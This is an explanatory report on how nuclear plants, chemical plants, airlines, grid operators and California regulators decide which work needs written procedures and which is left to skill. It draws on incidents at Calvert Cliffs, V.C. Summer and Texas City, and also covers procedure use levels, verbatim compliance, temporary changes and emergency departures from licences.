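Much of a mechanic's skill is manual, but deciding that a joint looks clean enough or that a layer of sealant is thin enough is a judgement, so Kahneman and Klein's conditions for judgement should apply. The NRC's three examples meet them fairly well, since a leak or a dead circuit clearly reveals a mistake within minutes. Tightening bolts by feel meets them poorly, because an overtightened bolt may hold for years, and by the time it cracks nobody connects the failure with the person who tightened it.

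The last premise depends on the equipment rather than the task. The same gasket leak may be harmless on a floor-washing pump but disable an emergency pump, so EPRI treats the consequence of error as a separate factor.

### Too much sealant at Calvert Cliffs

The failed bearing at Calvert Cliffs is a good test of these premises because the plant later blamed the failure on relying too much on skill of the craft. According to the NRC's follow-up inspection report, *Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Power Plant* (2002), the plant also found gaps between the skills it assumed its workers had and the formal training it gave them.

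The mechanic did have an instruction, because the manual limited the sealant to a thin film no more than 0.015 inches thick. The plant's second analysis found that a layer of that thickness could squeeze out somewhat when the mechanic fitted the bearing cap. A mechanic could therefore stay within the limit and still end up with sealant where it shouldn't be according to the manual.

NRC staff have been inconsistent about how much this mattered. The NRC's *Calvert Cliffs Unit 1* (2001), the original inspection report, rejected the plant's claim that the manual was the cause. A few months later, the follow-up inspectors accepted an analysis that listed the unclear manual as one of several contributing causes. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2004), a study of the accident risk, then named the manual as the cause and wrongly attributed that view to the original inspection report. Most plausibly,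 the mechanic exceeded the limit and the limit was also too loose.

The premise that people notice errors failed most clearly. Too little sealant causes a visible oil leak on the outside of the housing, but excess sealant ends up inside, under a closed cover. The plant found that its maintenance staff had applied enough to be highly confident that the joint would not leak. They would have learned this habit over years of seeing the leaks but not the excess sealant.

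The mechanic corrected the other mistake as soon as he got feedback on it. After the manufacturer's representative commented on the sister pump, he used less sealant there and on two other pumps the following year. But nobody went back to the pump he had reassembled a month earlier, and nobody entered the remark in the plant's system for reporting problems.

The plant missed other signs too. After a bearing failure on the same pump in 1996, staff found a lot of an earlier sealant in the housing. They attributed the failure to an unbalanced rotor and allowed a different sealant, but did not address the amount used. In September 2000, operators shut the pump down after about two hours because the bearing had reached 196°F. Engineers closed the resulting report because the temperature was not much higher than in earlier years.

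Mechanics and supervisors also regarded the job as routine, although by 2001 the plant was inspecting these bearings only every four years. Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence applies well to this feeling of familiarity without much practice.

The error was not tolerable either. The plant estimated its normal risk of reactor core damage at about 11 in 100,000 per year, and estimated that the faulty pump had added about 2 in 100,000, an increase of nearly a fifth. The NRC's 2004 study put the added risk somewhat lower, at about 1.2 in 100,000 for a year with the pump unavailable. The NRC rated the violation yellow, its second-highest level, which means substantial importance to safety.

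The plant replaced the written steps in the maintenance order with a reference to its existing turbine overhaul procedure. It cut the sealant limit to 0.005 inches and restricted where the mechanic may apply sealant. The lower limit deals directly with the problem because it replaces a judgement the mechanic had no good way to learn. The plant also gave its staff more training on sealants.

NRC inspectors looked for the same weakness in other jobs and found two orders that left critical points to skill. In the first job, workers had to put sealant on the threads of a drain plug in a safety injection pump, and the order didn't warn them about sealant getting into the oil. They put it only on the first few threads anyway and recorded this, which is how the exception is meant to work. In the second, workers chose a torque from a manual for the bolts of a pump coupling, but the order didn't require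 them to write the value down or have anyone check it. Nobody could tell from the record whether skill had been enough, a problem the order could have avoided by including a line for the torque value.

### Drilling into the floor at V.C. Summer

The other case comes from the V.C. Summer site in South Carolina, where contractors were building two reactors. In February 2015 a crew was preparing to pour a layer of concrete inside the containment vessel, the steel shell that surrounds the reactor. Seven upright steel bars were in the way, so the crew cut them off and drilled holes for replacements in the concrete below. According to internal emails that the NRC later released, the crew drilled ten holes, each 27 inches deep.

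The crew then filled the holes with water to prepare them for grout, but water leaked out of one hole. A camera showed that the drill had gone through the concrete and gouged the vessel about an eighth of an inch deep. In the same hole, the drill had cut a horizontal reinforcing bar that was part of the safety-related structure. Investigators found that it had also hit reinforcing bars at two other locations.

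Drilling concrete is an ordinary building skill, and nothing suggests that the crew handled the drill badly. The mistakes were in the layout and in identifying the steel bars, and skill with a drill would not have corrected them. According to Blythewood Online's *Training, Performance Root of Nuke Plant Damage*, a local news account of the NRC's inspection report, surveyors had marked a reference line a foot off because steel bars obstructed their chalk line, and a second crew took it for the true centre line. A field engineer then misidentified the bars after consulting the wrong drawing, and two engineers at Westinghouse, the reactor's designer, missed the mistake. The specified depth of at least 25 inches suited the bars the engineers had in mind but not the ones in the floor.

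Knowing when to stop is a different kind of skill, and it could have limited the damage. The site's procedures required the crew to stop if the drill hit reinforcing steel, and the supervisors to contact an engineer. The steel lay in the concrete above the vessel, so stopping there would almost certainly have saved it. But the field engineers let the drilling continue. Neither they nor the workers had been trained on core drilling at the site, and they didn't know which procedures governed it. The crew's pre-job briefing covered their own safety but not what the drill might damage.

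Construction workers may well notice that a drill has hit steel but see no reason to stop, because on many sites it is only a nuisance. An NRC inspector told colleagues that workers at another site had also drilled into bars in earthquake-resistant structures. Engineers had judged the result acceptable in most or all cases. Each judgment may be correct, but workers can learn from them collectively that hitting steel doesn't matter.

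The NRC's *Summer Unit 2* (2015) rates both violations at Summer as having very low safety significance, because the reactor was still under construction, contractors repaired the vessel, and engineers accepted the cut bars as they were. One was a failure to implement the coring procedures, which violated Criterion V. The NRC linked this failure to complacency because the builders had no adequate process for anticipating mistakes.

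The emails list the lack of a clear and effective work process for core drilling among the causes, even though written requirements existed. Both findings can be true, because a procedure that nobody on the job knows about leaves the work to skill, just as having no procedure would. At Summer, this seems to have happened without anyone deciding that core drilling should be left to skill alone. EPRI advises each plant to document which tasks it leaves to skill, which would at least require somebody to make that decision.

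After the damage, the contractor stopped all core drilling, kept the drills in the tool room and began checking whether other safety-related work had adequate controls. The crew had needed a short instruction with a maximum depth for each hole and an order to stop if the drill hit steel.

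## Where regulators in other industries draw the line

Under US nuclear rules, work needs a document if it can affect equipment that must function in an accident. Regulators of chemical plants, airlines and power grids also have to divide work between written steps and skill, but they base the division on other features of the work, including the phase of operation, the worker's role, and how complex or repetitive the task is.

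### Chemical plants: steps for every phase

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the US, issued its process safety rule in February 1992. The rule was meant to protect employees by preventing chemical accidents or limiting their consequences, according to OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992).

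*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* was still in force in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026. It applies when a plant uses, stores, makes or handles more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine, 100 pounds of phosgene or 10,000 pounds of many flammable liquids and gases. An employer can usually tell whether the rule applies by checking its inventory against a list. But a plant with 1,400 pounds of chlorine is not covered, although a leak there would be nearly as dangerous as one at a plant just over the threshold.

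For each process above the threshold, the employer must write operating procedures with steps for seven phases:

- initial start-up
- normal operations
- temporary operations
- emergency shutdown
- emergency operations
- normal shutdown
- start-up after an emergency shutdown or a turnaround, which is a long planned stop for maintenance

*Operating procedures*, a parallel federal rule on chemical accidents in the Code of Federal Regulations, uses the same list. Every phase needs steps, so nobody has to judge whether a phase is difficult or important enough to need them.

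The procedures must also cover operating limits, the consequences of going outside them, and the steps to avoid or correct a deviation. For a tank, they must state how high the liquid may rise, what happens if it goes higher, and what the operator should do then. Criterion V, the nuclear rule, requires acceptance limits but not an explanation of what happens when someone exceeds them.

For maintenance, OSHA bases its requirement for written procedures on equipment rather than phases. The employer must have written procedures to maintain the "on-going integrity" of six kinds of equipment: pressure vessels and tanks, piping, relief and vent systems, emergency shutdown systems, controls, and pumps. The employer must also have safe work practices for locking out and opening equipment. OSHA doesn't list individual maintenance tasks or say how detailed the procedures must be.

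OSHA's rule has no counterpart to the NRC's allowance for skill. Under a transitional provision, employers could excuse people already operating a process on 26 May 1992 from initial training by certifying that they had the "knowledge, skills, and abilities" to carry out the duties in the procedures. The plant still needed the procedures. All other operators must train on the procedures, with a refresher at least every three years. EPRI lets planners write less for a trained worker, whereas training under OSHA's rule is largely about the written procedure. In practice, employers can still rely on skill, because they decide how much to write and can keep the instructions for a simple job short.

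No outside body approves the procedures. The employer certifies every year that they are current and accurate, and it must audit its compliance with the whole rule at least every three years.

The rule is stricter about changes. Before altering chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must carry out a "management of change" review, which considers the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. A "replacement in kind", which is one that meets the design specification, doesn't need a review. A new gasket of the specified material is exempt, but a softer one is not. This is one of the clearest lines in any of these rules, because the mechanic can check the part against the specification. But somebody has to make that check, and a mechanic who believes two gaskets are the same, as the staff at Vogtle may have,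 won't ask for a review.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting part of a unit after a maintenance shutdown. They pumped liquid hydrocarbons into a 170-foot tower for three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed into a drum meant to catch such releases. The drum overfilled too, and liquid shot out of its stack (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2025). The vapour ignited, most likely at an idling pickup truck, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

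OSHA's rule required a procedure for this phase, and the refinery had one. Under it, operators were to fill the tower to the middle of the level gauge's range, about 6.5 feet from the bottom, with the outlet valve under automatic control. The gauge covered only a five-foot span near the base, so once the liquid rose past about nine feet, operators could not readily tell how much was in the tower. The gauge was also badly calibrated. About 16 minutes before the explosion, it indicated 7.9 feet when the liquid was at 158 feet.

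The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), used the refinery's computer records to reconstruct 19 start-ups over five years, including the one that ended in the explosion. In 15 of them the liquid rose above the gauge's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. In 14 the pressure went above the procedure's alarm limit. Only one of the 19 stayed within both limits. The refinery treated none of the 18 earlier start-ups as abnormal and investigated none.

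Operators overfilled the tower to protect the furnace that heated the liquid, which could be damaged if the level fell too far. The level often swung sharply during start-up (in 18 of 19 start-ups according to one passage of the Board's report, and 14 according to another). Filling the tower high and controlling the outlet valve by hand gave operators more margin. Across the 19 start-ups, the high-level alarm was on for more than 50 hours and the low-level alarm for about five. The Board concluded that operators understood the danger of too little liquid but not of too much.

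The procedure could have corrected this. It included opening the valve that sends liquid to storage, but didn't explain the danger of leaving it shut. It also had no instruction to compare the flow into the tower with the flow out. The refinery therefore had a procedure for the right phase, but it lacked the kind of explanation that OSHA's rule requires.

The list of phases also has no heading for a paused start-up. A night crew filled the tower and stopped, and a different crew resumed several hours later. The procedure had no instructions for pausing or resuming a start-up. An employer could cover pauses under "temporary operations", but it could easily miss the states between phases if it writes one procedure for each heading on the list.

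The refinery's managers also let operators and supervisors mark any step "not applicable" and use another method, without a management of change review. They still certified the procedure every year as up to date and complete. The procedure's opening lines called it a guide, although the Board noted that OSHA treats procedures as required instructions.

Following the procedure would probably have prevented the explosion, as BP emphasised afterwards, because a tower filled to 6.5 feet with a working automatic outlet would not have overflowed. But that doesn't explain why experienced crews had departed from the procedure nearly every time. The Board blamed managers for neither updating the document nor looking at how people were using it.

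A phase-based rule makes it easy to determine whether a procedure should exist, but it is much weaker evidence of how people carry out the phase. The refinery's managers could have found out how people carried out start-ups, because its computers held the levels and pressures from every one. Comparing one start-up's record with the written limits before signing the yearly certificate would probably have revealed the problem.

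### Airlines: manuals by role, checklists by phase

US airlines must prepare a manual and keep it current, under *Manual Requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations (as in force in August 2026). The manual may have several parts, but each part must contain the information appropriate to the staff who use it. The rule lists 26 subjects, including each crew member's duties, flying in ice or thunderstorms, refuelling, maintenance, and rejecting packages that seem to contain undeclared hazardous materials. The last is any other information relating to safety.

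In aviation, the worker's role determines what an airline's manual must cover. The manual must cover the duties of people who load hazardous cargo, whether or not the airline considers loading a complex task. The information must allow staff to do their work "with a high degree of safety", and they must have access to their part of the manual while they work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised these requirements in 2023 to reflect the use of electronic manuals, in *Updating Manual Requirements to Accommodate Technology*.

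The rule for cockpit checks is stricter. *Cockpit check procedure*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations (current in early 2026), requires an airline to provide an approved procedure for each type of aircraft. The procedure must include every item the crew needs to check before starting the engines, taking off or landing, and in emergencies involving the engines or other systems. It must be designed so that pilots don't have to rely on memory for these items, and the crew must follow it.

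A pilot who has taken off thousands of times still has to use the checklist, whereas a maintenance planner would normally write less for a task that familiar. The difference makes sense because the main danger in the cockpit is that a capable person forgets something. According to the FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), pilots sometimes believe they have completed an item when they have not, or see the switch position they expected rather than the actual one.

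The FAA's 2017 guidance calls for standard procedures that cover each crew member's tasks in each phase of flight and in any abnormal situation an airline can reasonably anticipate. The guidance is advisory, and the FAA still listed it as active in 2026.

Pilots still rely on skill for much of normal flight. They usually set up the aircraft from memory, using a practised sequence of actions called a "flow". They then go through a checklist containing only some of those actions, typically the most critical ones and others that confirm they did the flow correctly. One pilot reads out each item, and the other verifies it and responds. Like the test after a pump repair, the checklist is a way to check skilled work without describing every movement.

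The FAA is more cautious about relying on memory when a procedure has no list to back it up. It advises airlines to avoid "memory items", which are steps pilots must do without reading them. If a procedure does need memory items, it should have fewer than three, and none should require the pilot to choose between alternatives.

Pilots call the rest airmanship, meaning sound handling of the aircraft and good judgement. It includes keeping control in rough air, working out what has gone wrong, and asking for the right checklist. The FAA wants airlines to state who is responsible for controlling the aircraft and analysing the situation, but a checklist can't do either. Pilots also need airmanship in situations no one anticipated, when a pilot's legal authority to depart from the rules in an emergency becomes important.

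The FAA sometimes advises against leaving even a very easy decision to pilots' judgment. Some airlines let pilots start the taxi checklist at any time during taxiing, so each pilot develops a personal habit for remembering it. The FAA warns that crews may then rush the checklist or forget it. It recommends tying the start of a checklist to a fixed event, such as reaching a point 2,000 feet before the line where aircraft wait to enter the runway.

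The FAA and OSHA also differ on whether a procedure should give reasons. The FAA advises airlines to put the rationale in a training manual, so that pilots see only what they need to carry out the steps and brief warnings about particular hazards. OSHA requires the procedure itself to cover the consequences of exceeding a limit. Each approach suits its setting, because a pilot may be reading in turbulence at night, while a refinery start-up takes hours and an operator has time to question whether a limit matters.

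Airlines need more outside approval for their procedures than chemical plants do. An airline writes most of its own manual, but it needs approval for cockpit checks and for any operating procedures that it revises from the approved flight manual and carries on board in its own manual instead. According to the FAA, some changes to a manufacturer's procedures also require the manufacturer to state that it has no technical objection.

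### Power grids: fixed steps or a choice of steps

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid. Its glossary distinguishes two kinds of document for grid operators.

An Operating Procedure lists specific steps that people in named positions should follow in order. NERC's example is a document for taking a particular transmission line out of service. The operator has to open the circuit breaker before the disconnect switch, because a breaker can safely interrupt a heavy current and an ordinary disconnect switch generally can't.

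An Operating Process gives general steps, with options the operator selects according to current conditions. NERC's example is a guideline for controlling high voltage. An operator might disconnect equipment that raises the voltage, connect equipment that lowers it, or ask a power station to adjust its output. The best choice depends on what is available and what else is happening on the grid, so a fixed sequence would often be wrong.

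A company can combine fixed procedures and more flexible processes in an Operating Plan. For example, a plan for recovering from a blackout may include a procedure for starting a generator without outside power and a process for keeping other companies informed.

Individual reliability standards create the duty to write a document, and the definitions only determine what kind of document an operator gets. They are still useful because they include a middle option between a strict sequence and no document at all. That option would suit electrical troubleshooting at a nuclear plant.

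The distinction depends on whether the writer can fix the right order of steps in advance, which is often easier to settle than whether a task is complex. But it doesn't indicate how dangerous a task is. Controlling high voltage can matter more to the grid than switching out one line, yet the operator has more freedom in doing it. A company could also call a document a process just to avoid committing to an order, so reviewers should ask what the options are and why an operator might need them.

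The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, accepted four new and 18 modified glossary definitions in March 2026. According to FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), they accompanied 11 revised standards on protecting critical infrastructure. The package covered cyber-security, not how operators carry out switching or control voltage.

### California: hazard, complexity and repetition

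The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) provides guidance on the state's maintenance standards for power plants. The undated guidance calls for written procedures for all work that could endanger people or equipment, disturb the plant's operation, make it less reliable or create a significant economic risk. It adds that a job's complexity is a good indicator of whether it needs a written procedure.

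The guidance also calls for procedures for preventive maintenance and for complex, repetitive tasks that people need to perform consistently. California therefore favors written procedures for frequent tasks, a disputed point, provided the tasks are also complex. The plant can also use these procedures for planning, because they can record the tools, parts, skills and time a job needs as well as the steps.

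Writers should match the procedure to the knowledge and skills of the people who will use it. Someone who represents those users and didn't write the procedure should verify it. The plant should then check that it works in practice, for instance on a mock-up or during its first use. At a minimum, the maintenance manager or a delegate approves it. The procedure may serve only as background information for tasks that workers can do without looking at it.

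Under a companion set of CPUC planning standards, every job needs at least an assessment of how much planning it requires "beyond assignment to craft", meaning beyond handing it to someone in the right trade. The amount of detail depends on the job's complexity, its significance for the plant's operation, and the workers' training, experience and skills. Nobody seems to have made such an assessment for the core drilling at V.C. Summer.

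The standards also allow some freedom in troubleshooting. Plants should plan it systematically and, where appropriate, use approved documents that limit its scope and control any changes to the equipment's configuration. This resembles NERC's middle option, but the CPUC applies it to maintenance.

The Californian approach is too broad. Almost any job with a wrench could injure someone, so the guidance, taken literally, requires a written procedure for all of them. A planner who took a more practical view would decide by the job's complexity, but the guidance gives no way to measure that. Two competent planners could therefore defend opposite decisions about whether work on the same valve needs a procedure.

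### The same task under each rule

| Industry | What triggers the duty | Who approves | Where skill is admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Equipment: work that can affect a safety function, plus a list of activities | The plant's authorised reviewers | In place of detailed steps for common maintenance skills |
| Chemical plants | Quantity of chemical, then phase of operation; type of equipment for maintenance | The employer, which certifies operating procedures yearly | No stated exception, but the employer chooses the level of detail |
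| Airlines | Role for the manual; phase of flight and emergencies for cockpit checks | The airline for most of the manual; the FAA for cockpit checks and flight manual procedures | Handling the aircraft, diagnosing problems, and doing flows before a checklist |
| Power grids | Individual standards; the type of document depends on whether the order is fixed | No approver in the definitions | Choosing among the options in an Operating Process |
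| California power plants | Hazard, complexity and repetition | The maintenance manager or a delegate, at a minimum | Simple work that needs only assignment to a trade |

Replacing a pump gasket shows how much the triggers differ. A chemical plant can quickly tell that it needs written maintenance procedures if the pump is in a process above the threshold, because pumps are on OSHA's list of equipment. But OSHA gives no guidance on whether one line about the gasket is enough. A nuclear plant first has to establish whether the pump is safety-related, which takes longer. The NRC's guidance is then more useful than OSHA's, because it specifies that the job needs a document but may not need detailed steps.

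An airline's manual must include maintenance instructions, so a mechanic replacing a gasket in an aircraft's fuel pump should have some, but the rule doesn't specify how detailed they must be. On the grid, NERC's definitions would apply to the operators who take a leaking transformer out of service, but not to the mechanic who reseals it. The outcome is least certain under California's criteria, because the planner has to weigh whether the job is simple enough to leave to a mechanic's skill against the risk that a leak from a high-pressure water pump could badly burn someone.

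The rules are much more alike on putting equipment back into operation. The nuclear list includes starting safety systems, OSHA names start-up as a phase, and airlines need an approved check before starting engines. A fixed Operating Procedure suits returning a transmission line to service for the same reason it suits removing one. Even the CPUC, which leaves much maintenance to judgement, calls for checklists or something comparable whenever a plant changes its mode of operation.

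The phase of operation is the clearest trigger for requiring a written procedure for operating tasks, since people usually know when they are starting or stopping something. For maintenance, the type of equipment is a better trigger, because a mechanic may do the same job in any phase. Complexity is more useful for deciding how much to write than whether to write a procedure.

Role matters because it identifies who must act. At Texas City, the lead operator gave the instructions for routing the liquid by phone and radio, and nobody wrote them in the logbook or the procedure. The lead operator believed he had said not to send the light product to its usual tank. The operator at the control board understood that he should not send the heavy product to storage, and he kept the outlet valve shut. A written step addressed to the board operator, naming the valve and when to open it, could have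 prevented that misunderstanding.

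## How detailed steps must be and when operators may depart from them

A plant that has written a procedure still has to decide how often workers must read it, how closely they must follow its wording, and what they should do when the wording is wrong. The NRC treats these decisions as a subject for their own written procedure, and its 1978 list includes "Procedure Adherence and Temporary Change Method" among the administrative topics.

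### Levels of use

Nuclear plants assign each procedure a level of use. *Human Performance Tool Spotlight*, an article on following procedures, lists the levels as continuous, reference and information use. In continuous use, the worker holds the procedure while doing the task. In reference use, the procedure is at the job site, and in information use, it may stay in the library.

The names of these levels vary between plants. Larson (2011), in *Maintenance Dept. Procedures & Policies*, a training course for the Diablo Canyon plant in California, calls the middle level "periodic" and uses "reference" for tasks that people do from memory. A contractor trained there might leave a procedure in the office at a plant where "reference use" means the middle level.

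| Level | How the worker uses the procedure | Name at Diablo Canyon | Example from Diablo Canyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Reads one step, does it and signs it off before reading the next | Continuous | Work that could shut down the reactor |
| Reference | Reads a segment before, during or after doing it | Periodic | Overhauling equipment already out of service |
| Information | Works from memory and reviews the procedure as needed | Reference | Lubricating equipment, bolting |

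One procedure can combine levels. In a pump test, for example, a technician might follow the reference level when connecting the gauges and the continuous level when starting the pump.

Of Diablo Canyon's two stricter levels, continuous use is mainly for work in which nobody can undo a mistake, and periodic use is mainly for work in which people can recognise and correct mistakes before they finish. The lowest level is for very simple maintenance and for tasks that people do so often, typically daily, that they can reasonably work from memory without error. The procedure states the minimum level, and a supervisor can require a stricter one if the worker is inexperienced or the circumstances are unusual.

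Whether a mistake can be undone is a sensible criterion, but someone has to notice the mistake before they can undo it. The sealant job at Calvert Cliffs would probably have qualified for periodic use, since the pump was out of service and the mechanic could have wiped off the excess sealant. Nobody did, because the bearing cap hid it. Bolting is also a doubtful example for the lowest level. In the DOE's case of the broken compressor rods, the torque was stated, but the mechanic didn't use a torque wrench. A worker can reasonably do the hand movements from memory, but should read the torque value each time.

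### Verbatim compliance

Verbatim compliance means following a procedure word for word. At Diablo Canyon, according to Larson, workers must perform all procedures exactly as written and contact a supervisor if they can't. They must also do the steps in order, unless the procedure allows otherwise. Both requirements apply at every level of use, because the level only changes how often workers read the procedure. A mechanic who lubricates a bearing from memory still has to follow the written steps.

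Suppose a step tells an electrician to open breaker 14, but the only breaker in the cabinet is labeled 41. The electrician may be almost sure that the writer swapped two digits. Under verbatim compliance, the electrician stops anyway, because this could be the wrong cabinet or the wrong procedure. Workers at Diablo Canyon must stop if a procedure has a technical error, adds risk, doesn't suit the task, can't be performed as written or produces unforeseen results. They then put the equipment in a safe condition and talk to the supervisor.

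The plant also tells workers to use their "knowledge, experience and a questioning attitude". The two instructions apply to different decisions. Workers use their judgement to decide whether something is wrong, but the plant doesn't let them choose the remedy alone.

Hale and Borys's *Working to rule, or working safely?* contrasts two views of workplace rules from research since 1986. In the top-down view, rules are fixed limits on workers' choices, and managers should suppress violations. In the bottom-up view, rules are local and changing, and expert operators develop them. Diablo Canyon's policy is mostly top-down, but it relies on workers' expertise to find errors. *Understanding Procedure Development in Nuclear Domain with Practice Theory*, by Laarni, Koskinen and colleagues, argues that written guidance and operators' competence don't conflict and that safe work combines them.

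How strictly people follow a procedure is also separate from its level of detail. A mechanic told only to "Replace the gasket with part 2207" can comply fully and still do nearly all the work by skill. NRC's *Part 52, Operating Procedures Inspection*, a guide for inspectors at newer plants, allows for such procedures. Its checklist has dozens of questions, many about wording and layout, such as whether each step directs only one action. For a general procedure that relies on skill of the craft, inspectors skip 30 of these questions and go straight to watching someone perform or simulate the task, to see whether the procedure gives its users enough information.

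For more detailed procedures, the inspectors check whether readers can tell which steps they must do in a fixed order and which they may do in any order. Verbatim compliance is much easier to justify when writers make this distinction. Otherwise workers have to follow an arbitrary order as strictly as one that protects the equipment.

### Place-keeping and hold points

Place-keeping means marking the page so that workers don't skip or repeat a step. At Diablo Canyon, the worker circles the number of a step when starting it and draws a slash through the circle when it is complete or doesn't apply. If a phone call interrupts a mechanic at step 12, the next shift finds a circle without a slash and knows that step 12 may be half done. Workers also mark cautions and notes, which they must read before the step. If they plan to repeat a series of steps, they add a new set of marks in the margin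 for each pass.

These marks are only useful if workers make each one as they finish the step. Someone who does ten steps and then marks all ten is relying on memory, which place-keeping is meant to avoid.

A hold point, where work stops for an inspector's check, is best placed just before a step that would cover what needs checking. At Vogtle, an inspector could have checked the gasket's holes before the mechanics closed the cooler. Place-keeping, which helps workers avoid skipping steps, would not have helped because the checklist had no step about the holes. NRC inspectors check whether a procedure has adequate hold points and whether the people who verify the work are mostly different from those who do it.

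### Hale and Swuste's three types of rule

In 1998 the safety researchers Andrew Hale and Paul Swuste sorted safety rules into three types by how much choice they leave the people who follow them. Hale, Borys and Adams describe these types in *Safety regulation*. A goal sets a result and leaves the method open. It may be measurable, such as a yearly limit on a factory's mercury emissions, or as vague as "drive safely". A process rule sets out how to decide what to do, for example by assessing the risks before any new task. An action rule specifies a behaviour, such as wearing a hard hat on a construction site, or a physical state.

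A plant could write any of the three for tightening the cover of a pump:

- **Goal:** The joint must not leak at operating pressure.
- **Process rule:** Before tightening, work out the torque from the gasket material and bolt size, have an engineer check it, and record it.
- **Action rule:** Tighten the eight nuts in crosswise order, in three passes, to 80 foot-pounds.

Under the goal, the mechanic chooses the torque, the tool and the order. Returning the pump to pressure shows whether the joint leaks, but it may not reveal an overtightened bolt. Under the process rule, the mechanic shares the choice of torque with an engineer, and the record lets others check it. Under the action rule, the procedure writer has already made all these choices, perhaps years earlier, and the mechanic does only the handwork.

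An inspector can check compliance with the action rule without waiting for a leak. But if the plant has since bought softer gaskets, a mechanic who follows the rule exactly may crush one. Under the process rule, the mechanic would probably notice the change, because the rule requires looking at the gasket material. The process rule also takes longer to follow, and its reliability depends on the engineer's check.

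Hale and colleagues argue that somebody always has to turn a goal into specific actions. If the rule-writer doesn't do it, the person facing the risk has to, and needs the time, motivation, competence and authority to do it well. Action rules, which specify what to do, require less competence from that person, provided they suit the situation. But it takes more of them to cover the same range of work, and they have more exceptions. After a serious accident in which nobody broke a rule, investigators often point to a gap in the rules, and regulators fill it with another action rule.

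A rule's type also depends on whose choices it governs. Hale and colleagues classify OSHA's process safety rule as a process rule because it tells employers how to manage risks. To comply, an employer writes action rules for its operators, so the same regulation leaves the employer wide discretion but an operator at the control board very little.

Action rules are attractive in emergencies because people have little time to decide. But they are most likely not to fit when the emergency is unusual, and workers then need expertise to find another way. Many procedures therefore combine the types of rule. Diablo Canyon's instruction to stop, make the equipment safe and call the supervisor is a process rule for when an action rule has failed.

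### Temporary changes

A worker who has stopped because of an error in a procedure needs a quicker way to resume than a full revision. Many older US reactor licences allow a temporary change if it doesn't alter the intent of the original procedure. Two members of the plant's management staff must approve it, and at least one of them must hold a senior operator's licence for the affected unit. The plant's normal reviewers then have 14 days to examine the change.

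If a pump test calls for a particular flow gauge and that gauge is broken, using another of the same accuracy keeps the intent, since the test still measures the same flow. Leaving out the measurement or relaxing the acceptance limit does not. Many cases are less obvious, and approvers can judge them only if they know why the step is there. That is a good reason to record the purpose of important steps, even if the plant keeps the explanation in a separate document, as the FAA advises airlines to do.

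NRC inspectors at newer plants check that procedure changes go to the organisation that approved the original, unless the plant has designated another qualified one. They also check that the training department is told about changes and that temporary procedures show an expiry date. Without one, a temporary fix can become permanent without a full review. DOE guidance (1993) calls for temporary changes to be reviewed and authorised before use, and for users to know which changes apply.

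Making sure that users know about a change can be difficult. At Diablo Canyon, an immediate change to a document wasn't available on the computer system, so workers had to get it on paper. Someone who printed the procedure from the system would have had the old version. The plant guarded against this by requiring an "issued for use" stamp, valid for up to 31 days, and a new check before work began on each shift.

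A temporary change to a procedure is a small approval given in advance. Managers at Texas City were much less strict and let operators mark steps "not applicable".

### Departing from a nuclear licence in an emergency

Even getting two signatures may take too long in an accident. Until 1983, NRC rules did not permit departures from a licence condition or technical specification under any circumstances. The NRC proposed an exception in 1982, after a review of the Three Mile Island accident recommended a firm policy on the subject.

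The reactor at Three Mile Island had accumulators, which are tanks that use nitrogen pressure to push water into the reactor. During the accident, operators had to isolate the tanks while the cooling system was still at substantial pressure, to keep nitrogen out of the core. The technical specifications prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the need when the plant was licensed. The NRC also described other ways a licence could obstruct a good response. For instance, several failures at once could make emergency procedures conflict, or a routine test could fall due during an emergency and distract the crew.

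The exception is now in paragraphs (x) and (y) of section 50.54 of the federal nuclear regulations. Under paragraph (x), a plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence if four conditions hold:

1. There is an emergency.
2. The public's health and safety need the action immediately.
3. The action is reasonable.
4. No action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent".

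The last two words mean that operators only have to show that no lawful alternative was apparent in the time they had, not that none existed.

Paragraph (y) requires approval from a licensed senior operator "as a minimum". Under the 1982 draft, an ordinary reactor operator could have taken the action once a senior operator agreed. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky thought a senior operator should make the decision, because he understood that ordinary operators' training and tests didn't cover the basis and importance of the technical specifications.

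If more senior managers are available, the decision passes to them. According to the NRC's draft clarification, *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), these managers don't need a senior operator's licence or the agreement of anyone who has one. This follows the chain of command but fits poorly with Gilinsky's reasoning, since a manager without a licence may know less about the limits than the operator. The NRC left plants free to require approval from both the manager and a licensed senior operator, and a plant would do well to require both when there is time.

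The NRC left its own staff out of the decision. It argued in 1982 that requiring their agreement would shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator, and that the staff on site might not be qualified to give that agreement. Under the proposal, the plant would instead telephone the NRC, before acting if time allowed and otherwise as soon as possible. The NRC would review the action and penalise the plant only if the action had been unreasonable in the circumstances.

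The exception doesn't cover every case in which following the licence would do harm. Sometimes, outside an emergency, a temporary breach would require a plant to shut down with no benefit to safety. For those cases, NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* provides a separate process by which the NRC may choose not to enforce the requirement.

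The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*, a newer set of reactor rules, keeps the four conditions. The version in force in July 2026 requires a senior operator or a "generally licensed reactor operator" to approve the departure before anyone acts. The second kind of licence is for plants designed to limit an accident without relying on their operators, and even these plants need a licensed person's approval.

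### The captain's authority and Flight 1549

Aviation gives the authority to depart from the rules to one person, the pilot in command. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, section 91.3(b) of the federal aviation regulations lets the pilot deviate from any rule in that part, but only as far as the emergency requires. The pilot must send the FAA a written report if it asks for one. A similar rule for airlines extends the authority to prescribed operating procedures. Nobody has to approve the decision, since the captain may have only seconds to act and nobody more senior on board to ask.

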